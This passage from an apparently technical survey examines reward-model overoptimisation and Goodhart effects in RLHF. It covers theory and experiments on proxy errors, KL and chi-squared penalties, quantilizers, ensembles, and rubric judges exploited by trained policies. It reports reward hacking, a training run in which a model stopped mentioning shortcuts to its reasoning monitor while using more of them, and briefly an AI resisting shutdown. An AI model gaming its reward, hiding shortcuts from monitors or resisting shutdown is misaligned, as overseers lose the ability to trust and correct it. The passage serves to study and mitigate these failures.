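The reassuring theorems assume that error and target are independent, which is hard to defend for a learned proxy. A reward model that scores longer answers higher makes its largest errors on long, padded answers rather than at random. In Gans's example, the spurious feature is strongest in the worst answer, and optimisation does harm even though no error exceeds 0.28.

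Normally distributed errors can also do harm if they are larger for bad options. Suppose again that half of all answers are good and half are bad. The errors average zero for both groups, but their standard deviation is 0.5 for good answers and 1 for bad ones. Among answers that score above 1, 76% are good. This share falls to 50% above 2 and to 2% above 3. The overall correlation between proxy and target is still positive, so a check on ordinary answers would look encouraging.

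Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normally distributed and their typical size varies with the target value, extreme selection leads to whichever target value has the largest errors. In one simulated case, best-of-n selection eventually did harm even though the proxy ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which removing errors makes the result worse. The target is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the target is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. If every option had errors with that standard deviation, selecting for higher scores would raise the target value without limit. When options outside that range are scored accurately, nearly all the highest scores go to options within it, so the gain is bounded. The paper gives the limiting target value as 0, but the stated distributions lead to 1.

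El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a target and an error for which selecting for ever higher proxy values drives the target towards minus infinity, so the worst-case loss is unbounded. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every target value, so checking its mean and variance would not reveal the problem. Only the thickness of the error's tail varies with the target, and the tail is thickest where the target is lowest.

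One simulation models a recommender system whose users come to prefer whatever they have already seen. The proxy underestimates this effect, and its correlation with the target is 0.8. Among 100,000 candidate algorithms, the best one has a target value of 56,539, while the one with the highest proxy score has a target value of 986.

Dependence does not always do harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a target and an error that are jointly normal and may be correlated. If a is the variance of the target, b that of the error and c their covariance, then for a high threshold m

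average target value above the threshold ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If the target and the error are jointly normal, the expected target value keeps rising with the proxy score whenever the target varies more than the error does. It falls only if c, the covariance of the target and the error, is below −a, where a is the target's variance. For example, with a = 1, an error variance of b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of proxy score lowers the expected target value by a quarter of a point. The proxy and the target are then negatively correlated from the start, so anyone who checked would reject the proxy. A positive correlation on ordinary options therefore rules out a later reversal in the jointly normal case.

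The other example combines a heavy-tailed error with a light-tailed target that cannot fall below zero, and large errors occur mainly when the target is low. Selection pushes the target down to zero, and the target falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. This reverses the usual expectation that heavier tails are worse. The shape of the tail is therefore informative only if we also know something about which options have the large errors.

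### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues used their gold model to measure how the target changes as optimisation continues. The policies and reward models belonged to the GPT-3 generation. The researchers expressed distance from the base policy as d = √KL and found that two simple formulas fitted the gold score R:

- **Best-of-n:** R = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R = d(α − β log d)

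Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly it turns into a loss. The values of α and β differ for each method and each reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning is unreliable very close to the base policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL is four times as large. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at 4 nats, or about 150 draws, and the gain would disappear at 16 nats, or about 24 million draws. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at e times that distance, where the KL is about 7.4 times as large.

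The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 draws and then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data.

With the same policy and the same amount of training data, larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of model size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size and only β fell as size increased, so the peak gold score for a larger reward model could be predicted from smaller ones.

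More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above it, larger reward models generally improved faster as comparisons were added. Quadrupling the amount of data gave a clear improvement, but training on the same data four times made no difference.

The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. Gao and colleagues, who compared only these two sizes, had expected the larger policy to overoptimise sooner.

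They attribute part of the shortfall in α to regressional error and most of β to extremal error, which arises as policies move away from the answers the reward model was trained on. Independent normal noise alone could not produce their curves, because the gold score would then always rise with the proxy score. They did not expect adversarial effects, since their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for more capable systems.

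The fall in the gold score seems to conflict with the light tails that Kwa and colleagues measured. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors depended on the target, because answers that exploited the reward model also had features that the gold model penalised. But they did not test OpenAI's reward models, which may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

Not every imperfect proxy makes the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a proxy that is too high by the same amount everywhere still ranks all options correctly, so using it for best-of-n does no harm. The true reward can also fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the errors relate to the target.

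## Deciding how hard to optimise

A developer would get the most from a flawed proxy by stopping optimisation at the peak of Gao and colleagues' gold-score curves, but finding the peak requires the gold score. Without it, the developer must decide how hard to optimise from what else they know about the proxy, such as how much data went into it or how well it correlates with the target.

### How much optimisation the data can support

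Aouad and colleagues ask how large a KL budget a given number of comparisons can justify. In their model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes any given answer suitable with probability p. The base policy picks a suitable answer without regard to reward. A second policy picks one after seeing M comparisons, and its KL divergence from the base policy can be at most K nats. Its average gain in true reward is then limited by

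gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof has one part for K and one for M. Raising the average of a normally distributed quantity by x standard deviations takes at least x²/2 nats, so K nats can raise it by at most √(2K) standard deviations. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so the expected quality of those others is only average. Even with the exact reward of every compared answer, the policy could do no better than take the best of about 2pM, and the highest of N normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log N).

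With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, 2pM is 6,000 and its natural logarithm is 8.7. A KL budget above 8.7 nats therefore cannot raise the limit above 4.17σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the useful budget to 11.0 nats, but would raise the limit by only 12%, to 4.69σ.

Aouad and colleagues prove that a smaller gain is achievable. Their construction uses the comparisons to rank every pair among √(2M) answers, about 775 here. Only about eight of these suit a given prompt, so the guaranteed gain stops growing at a budget of log 7.75, or about 2 nats. For these values, the theory therefore leaves the useful budget between 2 and 9 nats. The gap between the two limits on the gain narrows to a factor of √2 as M grows.

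p represents, in stylised form, how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to another, and nobody can measure it directly. A real reward model also learns about answers that resemble the compared ones. The theoretical model excludes this because it treats all rewards as independent.

The theorem limits the gain but does not show that a larger budget does harm. In the construction, an answer's proxy score is its expected true reward given the comparisons, like the corrected estimates in Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse, so optimising further against it does no good but also no harm. Aouad and colleagues note that in a closely related model, optimising over a large space of outcomes very probably ends in catastrophe, so limited capability can do better than full capability.

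To test the law, they trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. With accurate labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks for proxies of all three sizes. It explained about 95% to 96% when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy with accurate labels, a curve based on √M explained only 80% and a straight line in M only 57%, but a curve based on log M fitted about as well as the predicted form.

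This is good evidence about how the attainable gain grows with data, but weaker support for setting K from M, because the researchers used the gold model to find each peak and a developer would not have that model.

### Using the correlation between proxy and target

A second approach starts from the correlation r between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy. *Correlated Proxies* proves a minimum for the true gain that holds whatever the distribution of the rewards. It measures the change in behaviour by the *chi-squared divergence*. For each state and action, divide how often the new policy visits it by how often the base policy does, average this ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtract 1. Write χ² for the result. If both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

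true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ]

The derivation takes a few lines. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and call them Z (true) and Z̃ (proxy). Define the error as e = Z̃ − rZ. Under the base policy, e has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². With μ for the new visit frequencies and μ₀ for the old ones, the average error under the new policy is

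Σ μe = Σ (μ − μ₀)e = Σ [√μ₀ × e] × [(μ − μ₀)/√μ₀] ≤ √(1 − r²) × √χ²

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a sum of products by the sizes of the two factors. The proxy gain equals r times the true gain plus the average error, so rearranging gives the result.

Suppose r = 0.7 and the proxy scores are normally distributed. For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), assuming a continuous ranking. The table compares the guaranteed gain with the gain if proxy and target are jointly normal.

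| n | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 4.26 | 1.54 | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 7.26 | 1.77 | −0.23 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 49.3 | 2.51 | −3.58 | 1.76 |

The guarantee is highest at n = 4 and disappears after n = 11. Someone who knew only the correlation and had to avoid ending up below the base policy would not go past n = 11. If the errors were harmless, this caution would sacrifice a good deal of possible improvement. With a correlation of r = 0.95, the guarantee would still be positive at n = 100.

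In Gans's example, where the correlation r is 0.88, the bound is close to the actual change in quality. It guarantees that best-of-4 raises quality by at least 0.078, and the actual rise is 0.101. For best-of-19, it allows quality to fall by at most 0.0024, and the actual fall is almost exactly that. But the sample used to estimate r has to include the rare answer C, and a sample of 50 answers would miss C more than a third of the time. The estimated correlation would then be 1, and the bound would seem to show that any amount of optimisation is safe.

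### Penalising chi-squared divergence

A developer can turn the bound into a training objective by maximising the expected proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). The base policy has zero penalty and zero gain, so the best policy under this objective has at least as much true reward as the base policy, though it might not have more. For every r between 0 and 1, *Correlated Proxies* constructs a task in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, but the bound doesn't guarantee a positive gain for any policy.

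The chi-squared penalty is harsher than the usual KL penalty on behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. Like a Rényi penalty, it depends on the average frequency ratio, so in the earlier power-law example, the policy with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats from its base has a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

The penalty also compares the states that the policy and the base policy reach, whereas the usual one compares only their choices in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, a policy can give only slightly less insulin than the base policy each time, yet over many steps the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* proves that a penalty on differences between action probabilities alone cannot guarantee an improvement in such tasks. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two penalties are the same.

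The researchers tested both kinds with proxies that had led to reward hacking:

- In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the target was low total commuting time. Unpenalised training produced cars that blocked the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could flow freely.
- In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions.
- In the diabetes simulation, the proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin.
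- For a language model, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the target.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
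| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not trained |

With the penalty on states and actions, the policy achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. Another variant, a KL penalty on states, did best there, with 21%. For the language model, the advantage over KL was small compared with the variation between runs. The language model was not trained on the "true" reward because that also proved hackable with enough optimisation.

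These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, and identifying it requires the true reward. The chi-squared and state-based penalties seemed to work over a wider range of strengths, which would help a developer who has to guess the strength.

### A rule for stopping early

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the true reward often rises before it falls. As in the theorem on unhackable proxies, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit frequencies, and each reward function rises fastest in one direction. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides and corners.

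Inside this shape, an optimiser can move straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy's and the target's directions is less than 90 degrees, the target rises too. When the optimiser reaches a side, it has to turn and move along that side, which may lower the target even though the proxy still rises. Each further turn makes the proxy rise more slowly per unit of distance and increases the risk that the target falls.

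Suppose the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, and the optimiser is now moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The proxy rises at cos φ times its original rate. The target's direction could be up to φ + θ away from the path, so the target can fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is when cos φ drops below sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × (the rate at the start)

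If θ is 30 degrees, the optimiser stops when the proxy rises at less than half its original rate. If the next side lies at 70 degrees to the proxy's direction, the proxy would rise along it at only 0.34 of that rate, so the optimiser stops. Continuing would change a target of the same size as the proxy by between −0.17 and +0.77 per unit of distance, so stopping avoids a possible small loss but gives up a possible larger gain.

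Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this matters by drawing pairs of true and proxy rewards at random in small simulated environments such as grids and trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend early stopping mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

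The stopping rule requires an upper limit on the angle. If the angle exceeds that limit, the policy may do as badly as one trained without the rule, while setting the limit too high only makes training stop too soon. Expert judgements of the true reward could provide an estimate, but the sampled STARC distances in the robot arm task were far too high for equivalent rewards, and an error like that would end training almost at once. In large environments, calculating how often a policy visits each state also takes a lot of computation and gives imprecise results.

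Karwowski and colleagues also give a training objective that accounts for θ by subtracting tan θ times the component of the visit frequencies perpendicular to the proxy's direction. The policy that maximises this objective has the best worst-case value of all policies, not only those along one training path.

### Choosing at random from the best options

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, which limits optimisation by choosing at random among good options. It ranks the base policy's options by proxy score and draws one from the top share q (the top 10% if q = 0.1), keeping the options' relative probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base policy, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

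Quantilizing, which samples from the top fraction q of the base policy's options as ranked by the proxy, makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. The expected harm that the proxy overlooks is therefore at most 1/q times its level under the base policy, or ten times for q = 0.1. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also shows that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. For instance, taking the best of ten samples has the same tenfold limit, but if scores are normally distributed, it raises the proxy by an average of 1.54 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 for a draw from the top 10%.

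The bound can be used to choose q. Suppose proxy scores are normally distributed and harm that the proxy overlooks lowers the base policy's value by an average of 0.01 standard deviations. Drawing from the top 10% guarantees a gain of 1.75 − 0.1 = 1.65 before subtracting the base policy's own harm. The top 3% guarantees about 2.27 − 0.33 = 1.93, the top 1% guarantees 2.67 − 1 = 1.67, and the top 0.1% guarantees only −6.6. The best q is close to 3%, and would be larger if the overlooked harm were greater.

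In Gans's example, drawing from the top half of answers (q = 0.5) gives A 96% of the time and C 4% of the time. The average quality is 0.88, higher than in any row of the best-of-n table. A q of 0.02 is too small, because drawing from the top 2% always gives C.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a quantilizer's guarantee depends on the direction of the proxy's errors. The guarantee holds if the target never exceeds the proxy by more than a known amount. If the proxy can underrate options without limit, large hidden benefits among low-scoring options could cancel out large hidden harms among high-scoring ones. The average error under the base policy would then look small, but a quantilizer would select the harms without the benefits. In that case, only imitating the base policy has a guarantee.

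Carey compared quantilizers with imitation and full optimisation in three games. In one, the proxy rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, and the optimiser learned to fall over. Quantilizers achieved more true reward than the optimiser in all three games. The strictest quantilizer did much better than imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers learned from a limited set of human demonstrations and only approximated the top share, which may explain the difference.

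A quantilizer is only as safe as its base policy, since mistakes the base policy often makes remain likely. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that drawing from the top tenth can make an action up to ten times as likely as under the base policy, so over ten steps a particular sequence of actions could become up to ten billion times as likely.

### Lowering scores where reward models disagree

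The methods so far limit how far a policy can move. *Pessimism* instead changes the proxy by lowering the score of any answer whose reward estimate is uncertain. A common way to estimate this uncertainty is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and measure how much their scores differ. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes combining these scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The following example uses a multiple of 1.

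| Answer | Scores from three models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Fools two models | 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Fools all three | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Of the first two answers, the bad one scores higher under the mean, but the sound one scores higher under both pessimistic rules. The answer overrated by every model scores highest under all three rules because the models agree about it.

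The same limit applies to averaging models, which brings the proxy closer to the gold reward only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of k models has an error variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6, and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy is close enough to the gold reward under the base model, gains in the proxy carry over to the gold reward, and uses this result to derive how fast averaging helps.

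Reward models often make the same mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which conservative scoring substantially reduced overoptimisation, particularly when the labels were noisy. Ensembles whose members had separate pretraining held up better than those that differed only in fine-tuning, but neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all the members shared some failures. In another reviewed study, the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual error, partly because all the members came from a single language model. The review concludes that estimating the shared risk requires information from outside the ensemble.

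*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using other models' judgements as the reward, without access to the correct answers. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother than using one. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The model seems to have found strategies that exploited all the evaluators.

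Pessimism can also be applied without an ensemble of separate reward models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies directly on preferences, treats each as an implicit reward estimate and uses the lowest estimate. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an uncertainty estimate from each score in best-of-n, building on a technique that uses a network's prediction errors to detect unfamiliar inputs. Its proof that this method beats ordinary best-of-n applies to a simplified setting that is not meant as a realistic model of language. Such an estimate could flag a strange answer that every reward model overrates, but it would miss a familiar kind of flattery.

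### What each method assumes about the error

| Method | What the developer must know | Assumption about the error | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL budget based on data | Number of comparisons and how well they carry over between prompts | The comparisons reflect the target, apart from random noise | Judges share a bias |
| Chi-squared penalty | Correlation under the base policy | Errors can be large only where the base policy rarely goes | The sample misses rare bad behaviour |
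| Early stopping | Largest possible angle between the rewards | The target's direction is within that angle | The angle is larger than expected |
| Quantilizer | Average overlooked harm under the base policy | The proxy underrates options by a limited amount at most | Harm is common in the base policy, or choices repeat |
| Ensemble | No target scores | Models disagree where they are wrong | Models share a mistake |

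The ensemble is the easiest to use because it needs no judgements beyond those used for training, but for the same reason it does not protect against bias in them. The correlation, the angle and the average harm must all come from an independent assessment of the target. For the chi-squared penalty and the quantilizer, that assessment need only cover the base policy's behaviour, which a developer can sample before optimisation begins.

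## Detecting divergence during optimisation and revising the proxy

During optimisation, the proxy score is the easiest quantity to monitor but one of the least informative. The optimiser raises it by whatever means work, so the score can rise whether the policy is improving or exploiting a flaw in the proxy. In Gans's example, the proxy score rose with every row of the best-of-n table, while true quality rose and then fell.

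To notice the fall, a developer needs a second measure of the target, one that training does not optimise. This measure can take far more work per answer than the proxy, because it only has to score an occasional sample of answers.

### A panel of stronger judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used such a measure in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* to separate two causes of failure. The judge model may give credit for criteria that an answer does not meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. Stronger judges can expose the judge's mistakes by applying the same rubric, but they have to work without the rubric to expose its gaps.

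The researchers trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked answers to 300 test prompts per subject. The panel had no influence on training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in each subject.

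The researchers measured the judge's mistakes by the **exploitation rate**:

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

The rate is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria across all test prompts that all three panel judges reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it now but did not 25 steps earlier. If the training judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the first is the only one all three panel judges reject, the rate is 5/10, or 50%. Counting only new credits shows what the policy has learned over those 25 steps.

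| Subject | Exploitation rate, weak judge | Exploitation rate, strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly credited weight was for things the panel agreed were missing. This share rose by about 25 percentage points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters alike. It can rise because genuine improvements run out as well as because exploits multiply.

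The level under the strong judge is harder to interpret. On other data, the strong judge matched medical and scientific experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the 15–28% may be the panel's mistakes.

HealthBench gave a separate check on the medical runs, with a different judge and rubrics that physicians wrote.

| Training step | HealthBench score, weak judge | HealthBench score, strong judge |
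|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. (The paper gives the figure as a quarter, but its scores work out at 19%.) The policy still scored well above its starting point, so on this measure the actual proxy loss was negative throughout.

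### How judges go wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. The researchers had a language model describe the fault in each case and sorted the descriptions into three kinds:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36%).** The criterion asks for at least three symptoms and the answer gives two.
- **Treating something implied as stated (35%).** The answer recommends a test without the required reason, and the judge fills in the reason.
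- **Loose matching (29%).** The answer is on the right topic but does not make the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A developer could therefore look for the same mistakes in a judge before training starts. The most common mistake was accepting a two-part criterion when only one part was met. This could undermine the remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which gives credit for a group of criteria only if all of them hold, and so relies on a judge that checks every part.

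### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three large judges at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no judge at all, which they call the *self-internalization gap*. At each check, they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each test prompt. They then calculate the probability that the same policy gives each answer with the rubric in its instructions and without it:

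Δ = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

Suppose the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it. Then Δ is −0.3, which means the rubric makes each token about 1.35 times as likely. Δ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy's ordinary answers come to resemble those it writes with the rubric.

Those answers make a good standard because their quality is high from the start. The untrained model's medical answers scored 0.75 with the panel when the rubric was in its instructions and 0.25 when it wasn't, and the score with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training. The policy's ordinary answers move closer to this standard if it learns to meet the criteria, but stop getting closer or move away if it learns tricks that work only on the training judge.

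Within each of the four runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Any two curves that rise and then level off will correlate highly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end, so the weak judge's score never indicated that training should stop.

The benefit of stopping on time was small, though. In the medical runs with a weak judge, stopping at the peak of Δ lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, on a scale of 0 to 100, across the three policy sizes. Stopping at the peak of the training judge's score lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

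### When the rubric is the problem

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the final policy from the strong-judge medical run with the untrained model. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. The same three models, judging without the rubric, preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated both on a scale of 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
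|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while less than 9% was on avoiding something, such as a false statement. It is much easier to list what a good answer should include than every way in which an answer could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, 34.9 points, was for safety disclaimers, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

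The judges preferred the untrained model partly because their instructions told them to score conciseness separately and to rank a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors instead of measuring the proportion of claims that were false. As answers met more of the "include this" criteria, they contained more claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. A reader who wanted thorough answers might be less critical of the trained policy than these judges. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

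Still, the other two monitors gave no warning in the strong-judge runs, where the panel's score and Δ both kept improving until near the end. Both depend on the rubric, so they cannot measure what it omits.

A monitor can also stop working if training optimises it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run in which training put pressure on a model's written reasoning, which monitors check for signs of shortcuts. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

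### Changing the features as the state changes

When a monitor shows that the proxy and the target have diverged, the developer can stop the optimisation or change the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add regular checks to their model of omitted features. At each check, a person looks at the current state and either gives the optimiser a new proxy or switches it off.

Checks alone guarantee nothing, because an optimiser could destroy most of an omitted feature before the first check in return for a tiny gain in a counted one. In the worst case, the best choice is to switch the optimiser off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an optimiser that wastes nothing, as in their result on sensitivity.

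A proxy made of the features to which the target is most sensitive is reliable for small changes, so the person chooses those features again at every check. Each stage is guaranteed to improve the target if the optimiser moves slowly enough to stay where the current proxy is reliable. The guarantee ends when the target is as sensitive to an omitted feature, per unit of resources used, as it is to the features in the proxy.

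The happiness and beauty example shows why it matters how quickly divergence is detected. Suppose the proxy can contain only one feature and the state is (4, 2), worth 6, where beauty is the better choice. As the optimiser trades happiness for beauty, the total rises to 6.64 at (3.32, 3.32), the best feasible state, which a check at that moment would find. If the next check comes only at (2, 4), the total is back to 6. Happiness is now more sensitive, so the person switches the proxy, and the optimiser can return to (4, 2). With checks this far apart, this cycle could repeat forever without any gain.

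A second version always reaches the best feasible state, not just a better one. Its proxy contains the most and least sensitive features, and the others must be held fixed by the optimiser, which moves resources from the least sensitive feature to the most sensitive one until all features are equally sensitive. The proof assumes that the target has no increasing returns and that marginal costs never fall as features increase.

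Neth's objections to choosing features by sensitivity are stronger here. Any feature may have to be added to the proxy at some point, so people must be able to measure all of them. On the recommendation website, community well-being will become the most sensitive feature once it has fallen far enough, even if it is hard to measure. The proof that the second version reaches the best state also relies on Compactness, which Neth considers too strong. He still accepts the broader lesson that changing a proxy can sometimes prevent its failure.

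### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's own proposal, which he calls *chill optimization*, needs much less information. People build the best proxy they can and start optimising it. If the target begins to fall, they stop, try to build a better proxy and start again. They only need to tell whether things are getting better or worse, without measuring the target or any sensitivity. Unlike the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, chill optimization requires no limit on the angle between proxy and target.

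The rule does not guarantee the best state, or even an improvement, because the target may fall from the start. It also depends on noticing the fall, and Neth sees several difficulties with that.

If the target depends on things nobody can measure, people may not know whether optimisation is improving or harming it. With the medical policies, for example, someone who followed the panel's score under the strong judge would have continued optimising to the end, while someone who asked the same models to judge without the rubric would have had a reason to stop.

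Harm may be delayed, appearing only after optimisation has gone much further. In the earlier table for happiness and beauty, the totals along the path from (3, 3) are 6, 6.58, 6, 5.17 and 4.25. Someone who sees each total immediately will notice the first fall at the third state and stop there with 6, the same total as at the start. If they see each total one state late, they will stop at 5.17.

Changes in the target are not always caused by the optimisation. The target may fall because of a natural disaster or somebody else's actions while the optimisation is doing good, and outside causes can also raise the target and hide harm. This difficulty is much smaller in training a language model, because the developer can give the trained policy and the base policy the same prompts and compare their answers. A government that optimises a national statistic cannot make this comparison, because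 it has no copy of the country in which the statistic was not optimised.

There may also be legal or institutional reasons to continue, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Neth considers preventing this resistance more tractable than finding the best proxy for every state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's scheme has the same weakness, because it requires that the person remain able to change the proxy.

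### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changes the proxy at every training step without using any new information about the target. The method leaves out a random share of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. All answers to a prompt in the same step are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

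Sometimes leaving out a criterion is meant to counter shortcuts that work on every prompt. For example, a policy may satisfy "well-organized" by opening each answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the content. If that criterion is sometimes missing, the summary earns a reward less reliably.

Training of this kind rewards an answer for its lead over the average answer to the same prompt. Write wδ for what one criterion contributes to that lead, where w is the criterion's weight and δ is the answer's verdict minus the average verdict. If the method drops each criterion independently with probability f, then

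average lead = (1 − f) × (lead on the full rubric)

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × Σ (wδ)²

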